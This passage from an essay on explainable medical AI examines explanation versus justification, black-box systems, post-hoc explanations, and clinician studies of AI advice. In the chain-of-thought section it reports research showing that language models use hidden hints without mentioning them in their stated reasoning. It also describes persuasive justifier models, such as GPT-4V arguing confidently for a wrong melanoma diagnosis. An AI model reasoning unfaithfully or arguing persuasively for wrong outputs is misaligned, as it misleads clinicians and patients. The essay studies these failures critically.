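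### Explanation and justification

An explanation describes how someone or something actually reached a decision, and a justification gives reasons why the decision is right. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, take this distinction from Muralidharan and colleagues (2024). In their example, you see a colleague you dislike stealing office supplies, and you report him because you want him to suffer. Your malice explains the report, but the report is justified because stealing is wrong, which played no part in your decision.

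Software can produce the same mismatch. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a system that recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy for a patient called Hal. The explanation shows that the system gave a lot of weight to the fact that Hal plays badminton. This may accurately describe how the program works and still give Hal no reason to refuse chemotherapy. Conversely, an oncologist could write a sound argument for palliative care that has nothing to do with how the program reached its output.

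A reason that a doctor can pass on to Hal has to justify the treatment, because he wants to know why it is right for him. An explanation of the system's recommendation helps his doctor only if it leads her to such a justification.

### Critical engagement

Lim and colleagues think that explanations often lead to what they call critical engagement. A clinician who engages critically treats the system somewhat like a human colleague: she examines the grounds for its recommendation, then keeps or changes her own judgment in light of them. This requires a transparent system, one whose workings she can realistically find out about as far as they matter for her patient.

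In their first case, a doctor favours treatment X and the system recommends treatment Y. She looks at how it arrived at Y and finds that the patient's ethnicity was a factor. She investigates and learns that people of this ethnicity more often have a genetic disposition to a disease she had overlooked, so she changes her mind.

"The computer used your ethnicity" would be a poor explanation to give a patient, and by itself it would not have been a good reason to change the treatment. The doctor in this story had to find out what ethnicity stood for. She can then tell the patient about the genetic risk, which a test might confirm or rule out. Lim and colleagues also consider a case in which a powerful model wrongly links a condition to a patient's ethnicity and the doctor spots the mistake. The explanation looks the same in both cases, so the doctor can tell them apart only by investigating.

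Reasons can also be useful when the system agrees with the clinician. In another of their cases, a nurse has a gut feeling that a patient with breathing trouble is going into cardiac arrest, not having an asthma attack, but cannot say why. A system confirms the suspicion and points to a particular breathing pattern. The nurse can now tell colleagues what to look for and watch for it in later patients. Lim and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that people examine reasons less carefully when they already accept the conclusion, so the nurse should check that the patient really is breathing that way before passing the reason on.

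Sometimes an explanation leads to a reason that nobody had before. Lim and colleagues describe research on cardiac arrest in which a model's predictions depended on creatinine, a substance in the blood that doctors use to assess the kidneys. Researchers then developed a new score for choosing patients for a form of life support, and included creatinine in it. They still had to find out why creatinine mattered. A doctor who saw the same pattern in one patient would have had a hypothesis to follow up rather than a reason to give.

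### The black-box dilemma

In a second case the doctor again prefers X and the system recommends Y, but the system is a black box, so nobody can tell her why. If it has proved more accurate than human practitioners, sticking to X means knowingly choosing what is probably the worse treatment. If she switches to Y, she sets aside her own judgment without learning what was wrong with it. Lim and colleagues regard this as a threat to her integrity, meaning her loyalty to her own convictions. They cite the philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued that a person required to act against her convictions becomes alienated from her actions. The doctor could also make up an explanation for Y, but they consider that even worse, because she may deceive both herself and her patient.

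The threat to integrity is smaller than it may seem when the disagreement is about facts. A doctor who expects a normal potassium level but gets a high laboratory reading changes her mind without knowing how the analyser works. She betrays no conviction, because she was always committed to following the best evidence. Preemptionists would say the same about a more accurate diagnostic program. But Williams was writing about moral commitments, and Dr. Parker's view that this patient should not risk another bleed is much closer to a moral commitment than to a prediction about potassium. If she gives it up because of an unexplained "full dose", she loses some integrity, which she doesn't when she accepts a blood test.

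Transparency does not always remove the dilemma either. Dr. Parker may read PE-TER's reasons and find them weak, but the system may still have a better record than she does. Knowing the reasons helps her only if the output is more likely to be wrong when the reasons look weak to her.

Lim and colleagues make a weaker claim for transparency than many of its defenders do. They treat it as one benefit for hospitals to weigh against others, and they say they have not shown that it is necessary or that hospitals should prefer it all things considered. In an emergency, reading reasons may take too long. They cite a study of children in cardiac arrest in which each additional minute before the ambulance arrived lowered the odds of surviving to discharge by 12 percent.

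A transparent system may also be less accurate. Suppose it is right about 90 patients in 100 and an opaque system is right about 92. If clinicians follow whichever system they have, two more patients in 100 get the right decision with the opaque one. The transparent system is better only if its reasons help clinicians correct more than two of its ten mistakes, after subtracting any good recommendations they reject. So the value of transparency depends partly on how well people use reasons, which experiments can measure.

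### Is a good record enough?

In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether medical AI has to be explainable, and no trend over time. They describe Alex John London as a figurehead of the camp that puts reliability first. In the best-known case for this position, London (2019) argues that medicine has always relied on treatments whose mechanisms are uncertain, and that findings from rigorous tests are often more dependable than the theories that claim to explain them. In his view, a hospital that prefers a less accurate tool because doctors can understand it accepts avoidable illness and death. Others in this camp point to acetaminophen and several mood stabilizers, which doctors prescribe with good results although nobody fully understands how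 they work.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) defend a similar position, which they call computational reliabilism. They hold that evidence that an algorithm is reliable can justify believing its results even if no one can follow the computation. They add that this is not enough to justify acting on the results, and that physicians still have to deliberate about what to do.

Critics reply that the comparison with drugs is too generous to software. A drug that works in a trial usually works in the next city, but a program can fail at another hospital nearby. One program for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during its development but could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Critics also argue that a doctor who may not know how lithium works still knows which facts about the patient led her to prescribe it, and she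 can see that the trials included few patients of that age. With a black box, she doesn't know which facts led to the recommendation.

Blackman and Veerapen argue that a clinician can compare her patient with the people in the program's training data, just as she would with the people in a trial. To do this, she needs developers to disclose how they built and tested the program, but she doesn't need an explanation of each output. The comparison works well for age and ethnicity but less well for dim lighting or a new scanner, which a published description may not mention. An explanation of a single output could easily miss those too.

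Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, accepts that validation may sometimes be all a clinician needs, but argues that more is necessary when doctor and patient decide together. He uses an example from Bjerring and Busch, in which an opaque system ranks removal of both breasts as the best treatment for a woman with breast cancer. Her doctor can tell her about the side effects and the system's excellent record, but not why this operation is likely to turn out better than the alternatives, which she needs to know to decide.

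Holm correctly describes what the woman is missing, but it is a justification rather than the explanation he concludes the system's output needs. An account of how the program ranked the operations would help her only if the program ranked them on good medical grounds. Her surgeon might be able to give her the survival and recurrence figures from published trials without examining how the program works. If the figures don't favour removing both breasts, an explanation becomes important, because the surgeon has to find out whether the program has detected something that the trials did not show.

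Holm also notes that the choice of treatment depends on what the patient values, so even a perfect record of predictions could not settle it.

### Explanations added afterwards

Some systems are simple enough to read directly, such as a formula that adds up a few weighted facts. For more complex ones, developers often build a second, simpler model to explain the first. One method starts with a patient's data, *x*, and makes many slightly altered copies, for example with a faster heartbeat or a lower age. It runs the original program *f* on all of them and then looks for a simple equation that gives nearly the same results:

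*f*(*x*′) ≈ *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*′₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*′ₙ, for *x*′ close to *x*

Each weight *w* measures how strongly one input affects the output for patients similar to this one. If ten extra heartbeats a minute raise the program's estimate by four percentage points, the weight for heart rate reflects that. The weight describes only the program, so Dr. Parker cannot learn from it whether a faster heartbeat really makes a clot that much more likely. It may also be wrong for patients who are only slightly less similar, for instance if the program's estimate jumps once kidney function falls below some threshold.

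Lim and colleagues report Babic and Cohen's (2023) argument that all explanations of this kind fail to guide action or support accountability, because they do not give the real reasons for the output. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin says that they "must be wrong". Holm replies that scientists learn a great deal from models that are not strictly true. The ideal gas law, for example, helps people understand gases even though it simplifies how they behave. But physicists know when the gas law is inaccurate, while a doctor usually doesn't know when the explanation on her screen is. Holm agrees that explanations have yet to meet the standard of validated scientific models. Lim and colleagues count a second model as transparent only if it closely matches the first, and they leave open whether that is possible for the most accurate systems.

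Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that mattered most to the output, have another problem, which Holm calls the interpretability gap. Suppose the diagnostic program reports an embolism and its heat map highlights the shadow that Dr. Parker took for a flaw in the image. She learns that the program relied on the shadow, but not whether it can tell a clot from a flaw, which is the point in dispute. Holm notes that people tend to fill the gap with whatever they already believed. A doctor who had thought the shadow was a clot would probably take the same heat map as confirmation.

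Even a completely faithful explanation may be impossible to use. Lim and colleagues imagine a program that recommends palliative care because of the patient's yoghurt consumption, the number of plants in the hospital and the climate in which the patient grew up. They are more hopeful about an explanation that cites Hal's badminton. It could stand for an active life, they suggest, and his doctor could use it to start a conversation about what he wants. That conversation may well be worth having, but an active patient would normally be a better candidate for chemotherapy, so this reading makes the recommendation more puzzling. The doctor would also be inventing the missing step, which Lim and colleagues warn against in the black-box case. She avoids deceiving herself only if she treats her guess as a question and asks Hal.

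### A second system that makes the case

Muralidharan and colleagues propose justifying recommendations instead of explaining them. Their "justifiable AI" is a language model that receives another system's recommendation and writes one or more plausible arguments for it, whether or not these resemble the computation that produced the recommendation.

Lim and colleagues object that this is like a doctor hiring a brilliant rhetorician to defend all her decisions. He can make any conclusion sound convincing, including false ones, so his speeches should not make her patients trust her more. The problem gets worse if language models become better at arguing.

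Their objection can be put as a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the model makes a convincing case for right recommendations than for wrong ones. A convincing case is useful evidence only if the model sometimes fails to make one. Suppose a system is right 80 percent of the time, and the language model can make a convincing case for 95 percent of its right recommendations and 90 percent of its wrong ones. The ratio is about 1.06, and hearing the case should raise a doctor's confidence from 80 to 81 percent. If the model failed to make a convincing case for half of the wrong recommendations, the ratio would be 1.9 and her confidence should rise to 88 percent.

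The calculation applies to someone who is impressed by an argument without checking it. A doctor who checks what the argument refers to is in a better position. If the rhetorician mentions an ultrasound and she finds the report showing a clot in the leg, the clot is a reason for treatment no matter who brought it up or why. The objection therefore applies mainly to reasons the listener cannot check. An advocate can still mislead her by saying only true things and leaving out the old bleed, so someone has to argue the other side to guard against that.

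Lim and colleagues accept that a justifier that reasoned well and reported the primary system's mistakes could be very valuable, but they ask why one would not then use it as the primary system. One answer is that the two jobs call for different abilities. An image classifier may be best at finding clots on a scan, and a language model may be better at connecting the result with treatment guidelines and the patient's notes. Lim and colleagues also point out that the primary system has a track record, whereas nobody has tested the justifier's reasoning on new predictions. This is a good reason to keep both systems and to be careful about crediting the justifier's argument with the classifier's accuracy.

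### Does the stated reasoning produce the answer?

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. The model generates the answer partly from these steps, so they can make the answer more accurate. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, stress that the steps still may not represent how the model arrived at its answer. Users often see something less detailed than the steps, such as a summary by a smaller model or a label like "analysing".

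Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. They can test this by adding something to the prompt that influences the answer and checking whether the stated reasoning mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, by the AI company Anthropic (2025), put hints about the answer into the questions and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it.

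A hospital could run a similar test. Suppose a referral letter includes a colleague's guess that the patient has an embolism, and the model gives the same diagnosis, citing the fast heartbeat and chest pain. Staff can delete the guess and run the case again. If the answer changes, the guess influenced it, even though it wasn't among the model's stated reasons.

A reason that Dr. Parker can check for herself is still useful when the model's reasoning is unfaithful. The leg clot supports treatment even if it had no effect on the model's answer. But unfaithful reasoning limits what she can conclude from the model's reasoning as a whole. Refuting the stated argument doesn't show that the answer is wrong, because the answer may have rested on something else that is still sound. And if she finds the argument convincing, the answer may still come from her colleague's guess, in which case she would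 be mistaking his opinion for independent support.

Lack and colleagues also worry about how text that looks like thinking affects readers. They argue that it makes a program seem able to reason, and that readers who believe machines are superior then see the program as worth deferring to. Their paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment, but it cites supporting observations, including one from a study of paediatric care. Some participants in that study saw an explanation that conflicted with known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

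Lack and colleagues recommend actively discouraging people from asking models for reasons. This is sensible for text that merely narrates a thought process, but applied to every reason, it would deprive Dr. Parker of the line about the ultrasound, which she needed to find the report. A hospital could instead ask for reasons that point to something in the record, and expect staff to open it. Opening it matters because, in research Lack and colleagues cite, explanations with entirely random content still increased trust.

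### Do explanations help people reject bad advice?

If explanations work as Lim and colleagues hope, people should follow good advice more often and bad advice less often. Early results were mixed. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians on written cases of hospital patients and found that explanations did not improve results when clinicians did not really understand them. In dermatology, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) found that a system's predictions made clinicians more accurate and that explanations added no significant gain. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), which tested 76 dermatologists, found that explanations did improve accuracy over predictions alone.

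*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared four formats for AI advice among 153 primary care physicians diagnosing skin conditions from photographs. Some physicians saw only the system's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5 percent of the time. The prediction and confidence alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, compared with 17.7 when the written explanation was included.

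The difference of 8.1 points was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of about 4, so the study does not show that written explanations are worse, but it makes a large benefit for accuracy unlikely in this setting. Explanations did help physicians judge their own answers, which can help them decide when to ask a dermatologist. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI.

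Xu and colleagues also report that wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, and conclude that the physicians resisted bad advice. This is hard to judge because their accuracy was low to begin with. A physician who is wrong at first and then copies a wrong prediction is wrong both times, so her accuracy stays the same even though she was misled. Medical students relied on the system more than physicians did on the same task, which is better evidence that experience protects people from bad advice.

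The results are clearer for 623 people without medical training who had to tell melanoma from harmless moles, and they bear on what clinicians pass on to patients. When the system was right, written explanations raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and bare predictions by 8.6. When it was wrong, written explanations lowered accuracy by 21.1 points and bare predictions by 14.6. Explanations raised accuracy more overall because the system classified 10 of every 12 images correctly. If the effects stayed the same, explanations would leave people less accurate than bare predictions would once the system's accuracy fell below about 58 percent.

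In this experiment, GPT-4V wrote explanations for another model's predictions, much like the second system that Muralidharan and colleagues propose. When the other model mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V argued that the mole had the textbook signs of melanoma, such as two halves with different shapes. A dermatologist can look at the mole and disagree, but a patient probably can't. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. A clinician who forwards such an explanation without reading it gives the patient a persuasive argument that only the clinician could have checked.

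A second large experiment had more favourable results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients. One group worked without help, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a short output with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief comments, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Radiologists given the step-by-step argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help and 7.2 points more accurate than those given the short output. The 7.2-point difference was significant (P = 0.040) until the researchers controlled for the radiologists' backgrounds (P = 0.081).

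Spitzer and colleagues think that the steps helped radiologists notice errors. Their figures for how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model allow a closer look:

| Format | Diagnosis and explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis and explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short output | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
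| Step-by-step argument | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists copied far fewer mistakes with the step-by-step argument than with the ranked list, but about as many as with the short output. Those who read the arguments also agreed with correct diagnoses at least as often when the argument was faulty as when it was sound, which would be surprising if they were using the argument to test the diagnosis. Part of the step-by-step format's advantage came from more accurate advice, because GPT-4 diagnosed 80 percent of the patients correctly when it wrote out its steps and 75 percent when it did not. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the step-by-step format. But each radiologist saw only four or five wrong diagnoses in these two formats, so the figures in the last column are rough.

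Both experiments used versions of GPT-4. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so clinicians who use them should get bad advice less often, but we still don't know whether they will recognize it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports, as its title indicates, that physicians can become more accurate overall and still rely on wrong answers.

### Evidence for and against, and discussion

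In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Tim Miller (2023) proposes that systems stop leading with a recommendation. In his design, called evaluative AI, the person chooses which options to consider and the system provides evidence for and against each. Dr. Parker might enter monitoring and the full dose as her options. The system would list the small size of the clot and the patient's stable condition as evidence for monitoring, and the clot in the leg as evidence against it. For the full dose, it would list the leg clot as evidence for and the old bleed as evidence against. She would check the evidence and decide how much each item matters for this patient.

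This design reduces the risk of one-sided selection, since the system has to look for evidence against whatever it would have recommended. It also gives clinicians items they can check one at a time and mention to the patient. But it takes more time and may reduce accuracy. If the system is better than Dr. Parker at combining the evidence, hiding its overall estimate discards useful information. And if she never thinks of a short course of treatment, a system that responds only to her suggestions may never include it.

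The ranked list in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment resembles Miller's proposal, and radiologists followed its wrong top diagnosis in most cases. This shows that adding alternatives is not enough to make people consider them, but it does not refute the proposal, because the list named a best answer and the model chose all five candidates. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can seem complete, so doctors stop looking for other diagnoses.

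In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Shuai Ma and colleagues, 2024), the system still gives a recommendation, but the person and the system each rate the case on separate dimensions. They then discuss the dimensions on which their ratings differ, and either can revise its assessment. A language model conducts the conversation, using information from a separate prediction model. In an exploratory test on university admissions, people who used this design performed better and relied on the system more appropriately than people who received ordinary explanations. Admissions decisions are very different from emergency medicine, but the method would suit Dr. Parker's case. Her assessment and PE-TER's may match on the clot and differ only on the danger of bleeding, in which case the discussion can skip the scan and focus on how serious the old bleed was.

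In discussion, a model that replies fluently to every objection may also wear a doctor down, as the rhetorician would, without giving her any new evidence. To guard against this, she can ask after each reply what new fact it has given her to look up. Committing to a view before the conversation starts also helps. In Xu and colleagues' study, showing the written explanation first increased by 19 percentage points the share of physicians who were correct only on cases the system also got right, although the order made no difference to physicians' final accuracy overall. Spitzer and colleagues, by contrast, cite research in which early suggestions improved diagnosis and late ones barely helped. As a compromise, the system could start by showing the facts it found, such as the existence of the ultrasound, and hold back its recommendation until the doctor has written down her own.

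## How do professionals weigh algorithmic advice in practice?

If a doctor writes down her own view before seeing a recommendation, others can measure how much the recommendation changed her view. Psychologists do this in judge-advisor experiments, in which a participant, the judge, makes an estimate, receives another from an advisor (a person or a program), and then gives a final answer. Researchers can also give two groups identical advice and tell only one group that it came from a program.

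### Weight of advice

The standard measure is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Dr. Parker estimates a 20 percent chance of an embolism, sees a diagnostic program's estimate of 60 percent, and revises hers to 30 percent. She has moved 10 of the 40 percentage points between the two estimates, so the weight she gave the program's estimate is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the program, and 1 means she adopted its figure.

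The number cannot show whether the program deserved that weight. One doctor may move only a quarter of the way because she knows the program never received the referral letter, and another because she dislikes computers. To say what the weight should have been, we need to know how accurate both sides are and how often they make the same mistakes. Let *s*₁ be the typical size of the judge's errors, *s*₂ the typical size of the advisor's, and *r* the correlation between them. If neither side errs more in one direction than the other, the weight that makes the final estimate most accurate on average is

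*w* = (*s*₁² − *r s*₁*s*₂) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r s*₁*s*₂)

If the judge's errors are typically twice as large as the program's and unrelated to them, she should give the program a weight of 0.8. If the correlation is 0.5, the weight rises to 1, because her own estimate no longer adds anything useful. If her errors are half the size of the program's and unrelated, the weight falls to 0.2, so a weight of 0.25 would be about right for her. (For probabilities, the odds formula is the exact method, but the deserved weight depends on the same facts.)

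An average weight can also hide differences between people. A group average of 0.5 may mean that everyone moves halfway toward the program's advice, or that some people always copy it and others always ignore it. The measure is undefined when the advice matches a person's first estimate, even though agreement is a good reason for more confidence. It also works only for quantities, so when the choice is between monitoring and a full dose, researchers have to count how often people switch.

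### Aversion and appreciation

Early experiments seemed to contradict each other. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people watch a statistical model make forecasts, such as how well business students would do. Participants then bet on either the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. "Algorithm aversion" is now the general name for discounting a system's advice even when the system is known to be more accurate.

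Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* that participants relied more on the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. The participants were estimating things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph.

The two results are compatible because the experiments tested different conditions. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had seen the model make mistakes, while Logg and colleagues' participants got no feedback and could keep assuming that the algorithm was good. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, the preference for the algorithm also weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own, rather than between its estimate and another person's. The preference disappeared among national security professionals, who gave the advice less weight than laypeople did and were less accurate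 as a result. A doctor is more like these professionals than like someone guessing a stranger's weight, because she has her own opinion, relevant training and memories of the system's mistakes.

### A second opinion in Nigeria

Professionals can give algorithmic advice the right weight on average and still give it the wrong weight for most patients, so it matters whether they follow the good recommendations and reject the bad ones. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with 21 community health workers and 660 patient visits. The workers hold a three-year diploma and are often the main providers where there is no doctor.

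Each worker examined a patient and wrote a complete plan, with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. A language model then commented on the plan, and the worker could revise it. Afterwards a physician independently examined and treated the same patient, so no treatment was based on the model's advice. The physician later compared the worker's two plans without being told which one came after the advice.

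In response to the advice, the workers changed their prescriptions in 54 percent of visits, their diagnoses in 41 percent and their test orders in 33 percent. They reported that the model helped them provide better care in 95 percent of visits and made an error in only 0.5 percent. The error figure may be low because workers had to write an explanation when they reported an error. When they left the study, 10 of the 18 workers who answered a question about errors said that the model's advice had contained some.

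The physicians saw much less improvement. They had found something wrong with 64 percent of the original plans, and after the advice this share fell by less than one percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. The share of plans lacking a medication the patient needed fell from 38 to about 36 percent, but useless tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. Workers ordered fewer malaria tests for patients who did not have malaria, but they also added 27 tests for anaemia, one of which came back positive.

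The researchers then looked at the recommendations themselves. The model suggested 3.8 changes per patient. About 53 percent would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35 percent would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect. Workers followed 34 percent of all suggestions. Had they picked at random, 53 percent of the ones they followed would have been helpful by this standard. The actual figure was 58 percent. Dividing the average numbers of suggestions followed by the numbers made shows where they chose well:

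| Kind of change suggested | Followed, if it moved the plan closer to the physician's | Followed, if it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 37% | 34% |
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Care advice | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |

The workers accepted good suggestions about prescriptions and care advice noticeably more often than bad ones, but they accepted good and bad suggestions about tests at almost the same rate. The study did not examine why, but suggestions about tests may have been harder for them to judge. A worker who has often given a drug may notice when it doesn't suit the patient, whereas an extra test seems harmless and its result arrives later.

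Sometimes the advice was good but the worker misapplied it. In one case the model's advice was to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment. The worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the drug. The patient turned out to have malaria, so the treatment would have been right, but without the test, nobody following the plan could have confirmed that.

These figures depend on taking the physician's plan as correct. They also depend on GPT-5, a newer language model, which sorted the recommendations into helpful and unhelpful. Academic doctors who read the notes for 59 selected patients were far more positive about the advice. They found errors in 63 percent of the original plans, and the rate was about 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans. The physicians who had examined these patients saw no significant improvement. A manual check traced much of the disagreement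 to high blood pressure, which the academic doctors considered more worth treating. They may have known more about long-term risks, while the treating physicians may have known which patients would not keep taking the pills. Abaluck and colleagues could not tell which group was right.

The workers may also have been less careful than usual because their plans did not affect patients, or more careful because they knew they were being studied.

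### Red alerts in Kenya

A larger trial in Kenya tracked patients' outcomes when clinicians used the advice in real care. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics run by the company Penda Health. The patients saw 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly gave 52 officers access to AI Consult, a system that reads the patient's record as the officer fills it in and displays a green, yellow or red signal. The other 51 used the same record software without AI Consult.

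The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. It occurred in 2.2 percent of patients whose officers had the system and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the best estimate is that the system lowered the odds of failure by 23 percent (odds ratio 0.77, 95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the data are also compatible with anything from a 45 percent reduction to an 8 percent increase. Adjusted and raw results can differ in direction when the groups are spread unevenly across clinics, and here one clinic supplied 23 percent of the patients in the AI group but only 9 percent of the others.

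The researchers designed the trial to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2 percent to 1 percent, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. A panel of family physicians rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's records more highly. But officers could copy the system's suggestions into the record, so the higher ratings do not prove that officers made better decisions.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which signal a serious problem. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4 percent of the alerts and mostly so in another 42.4 percent. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel considered their response justified in only 28.4 percent.

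Most of these unjustified responses must have been failures to use good advice, because the panel rated only 82 of the 1,000 alerts neutral or worse. Even if officers responded wrongly to all 82, the other 634 of the 716 unjustified responses would be to advice the panel thought at least mostly right.

That interpretation relies on reviewers who were not at the consultations. An officer may know, but not record, that the patient cannot pay for a test or has already refused a referral. The disagreement between the treating and academic doctors in Nigeria suggests that such knowledge can change how doctors judge a recommendation.

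By each study's own standard, the workers in Nigeria followed too many poor suggestions, while the officers in Kenya ignored too many good ones. We learn little from either an adherence rate or a weight of advice until we know how good the advice was. A rule to follow the system more often would have helped in Kenya, but in Nigeria it would have led workers to follow more poor suggestions as well as more good ones.

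Both studies used models that newer ones have since replaced. The Kenyan system ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The AEA RCT Registry (2026) lists the Nigerian study's model as the September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1-mini, but the *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025) lists it as "GPT4". The registry entry is more specific and probably correct. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to reason better and call their results a benchmark for one point in time. Better advice would make following every suggestion less harmful, but people might not get better at noticing the remaining mistakes.

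### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite other available evidence against it. A doctor who relies on a system with an excellent record will sometimes repeat an error that nobody could have noticed. That is not automation bias, and she may have been right to rely on the system. To identify automation bias, researchers need cases where the person could see evidence against the output.

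In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong, but the radiologists had the evidence against them in the images. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 percent.

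A trial with a language model found a smaller effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan on six written cases. All had taken a course on using AI that included checking its output. One group received correct recommendations from GPT-4o, and the other received recommendations with errors planted in three of the cases. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 85 percent in the first group and 73 percent in the second. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

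The course evidently did not fully protect these physicians from wrong advice, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, because every participant took it. The planted errors also made the advice worse than a hospital would normally tolerate. The results show how people respond when the system is wrong. To estimate the harm, a hospital would have to combine them with its own system's error rate.

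### How radiologists use probabilities

In principle, radiologists could use Bayes' rule to combine a program's probability with their own evidence. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) compared professional radiologists with that ideal. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without the program's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Their accuracy improved with the history but, on average, not with the probabilities, which increased accuracy when the program's predictions were fairly certain and reduced it when they were uncertain.

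Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the program's information too little weight compared with their own. The radiologists also treated its output as independent of what they had seen, even though both came from the same X-ray, so they risked counting the same evidence twice. Double counting can move a radiologist too far toward the program's assessment and offset the underweighting, so her average weight of advice could look sensible even if the weight she gave the advice was wrong for individual patients.

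Experiments record people's answers but rarely show how people at work deal with a result that contradicts their judgment. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists at a large American hospital. Three departments used AI tools to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and children's bone age. In all three, the tools often disagreed with the radiologists' first judgment without giving reasons, which left the radiologists less certain.

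Only the radiologists who diagnosed lung cancer regularly used the tool's results in their final judgments. They questioned each result, going back to the images to compare it with what they had seen themselves. The other two departments did not develop this practice, and the results had little influence on their decisions. Those departments were discarding evidence without examining it, though they might seem to have been keeping control over their decisions. A department that wants its radiologists to weigh a tool's advice has to give them time to question it, because doing so adds work whenever they and the tool disagree.

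Clinicians who use language models do not always question them. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases. Left to themselves, the clinicians mostly used the model to look up facts or confirm an idea. They often scanned a long answer for one confirming detail and moved on. The model's influence is therefore hard to see in a log of questions and answers, because a clinician can consult the model about every case without ever using it to challenge her own thinking.

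### Child-welfare screeners

Professionals outside medicine have sometimes been good at noticing wrong advice. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether reports of possible child abuse or neglect need an investigation. A tool gives each report a risk score based on county records. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault as a natural experiment, calculating the correct scores and comparing them with the screeners' decisions.

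The screeners followed the tool's recommendation less often when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told them about the fault, so they must have relied on something other than the score.

One likely reason is that the screeners had heard the caller's allegations and could look up a family's history themselves, so they could see when a low score did not fit. The health workers in Nigeria also had information about the patient that the model lacked, but many of its suggestions concerned medical questions on which the workers had less training than the physicians. People can catch a system's mistakes more easily when they know how to interpret the evidence.

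The Allegheny result shows that screeners' disagreements with the tool were not random, but it does not show that the screeners were right every time they disagreed. They might find it harder to catch a system's errors if those errors were less obvious.

### Overriding to protect a reputation

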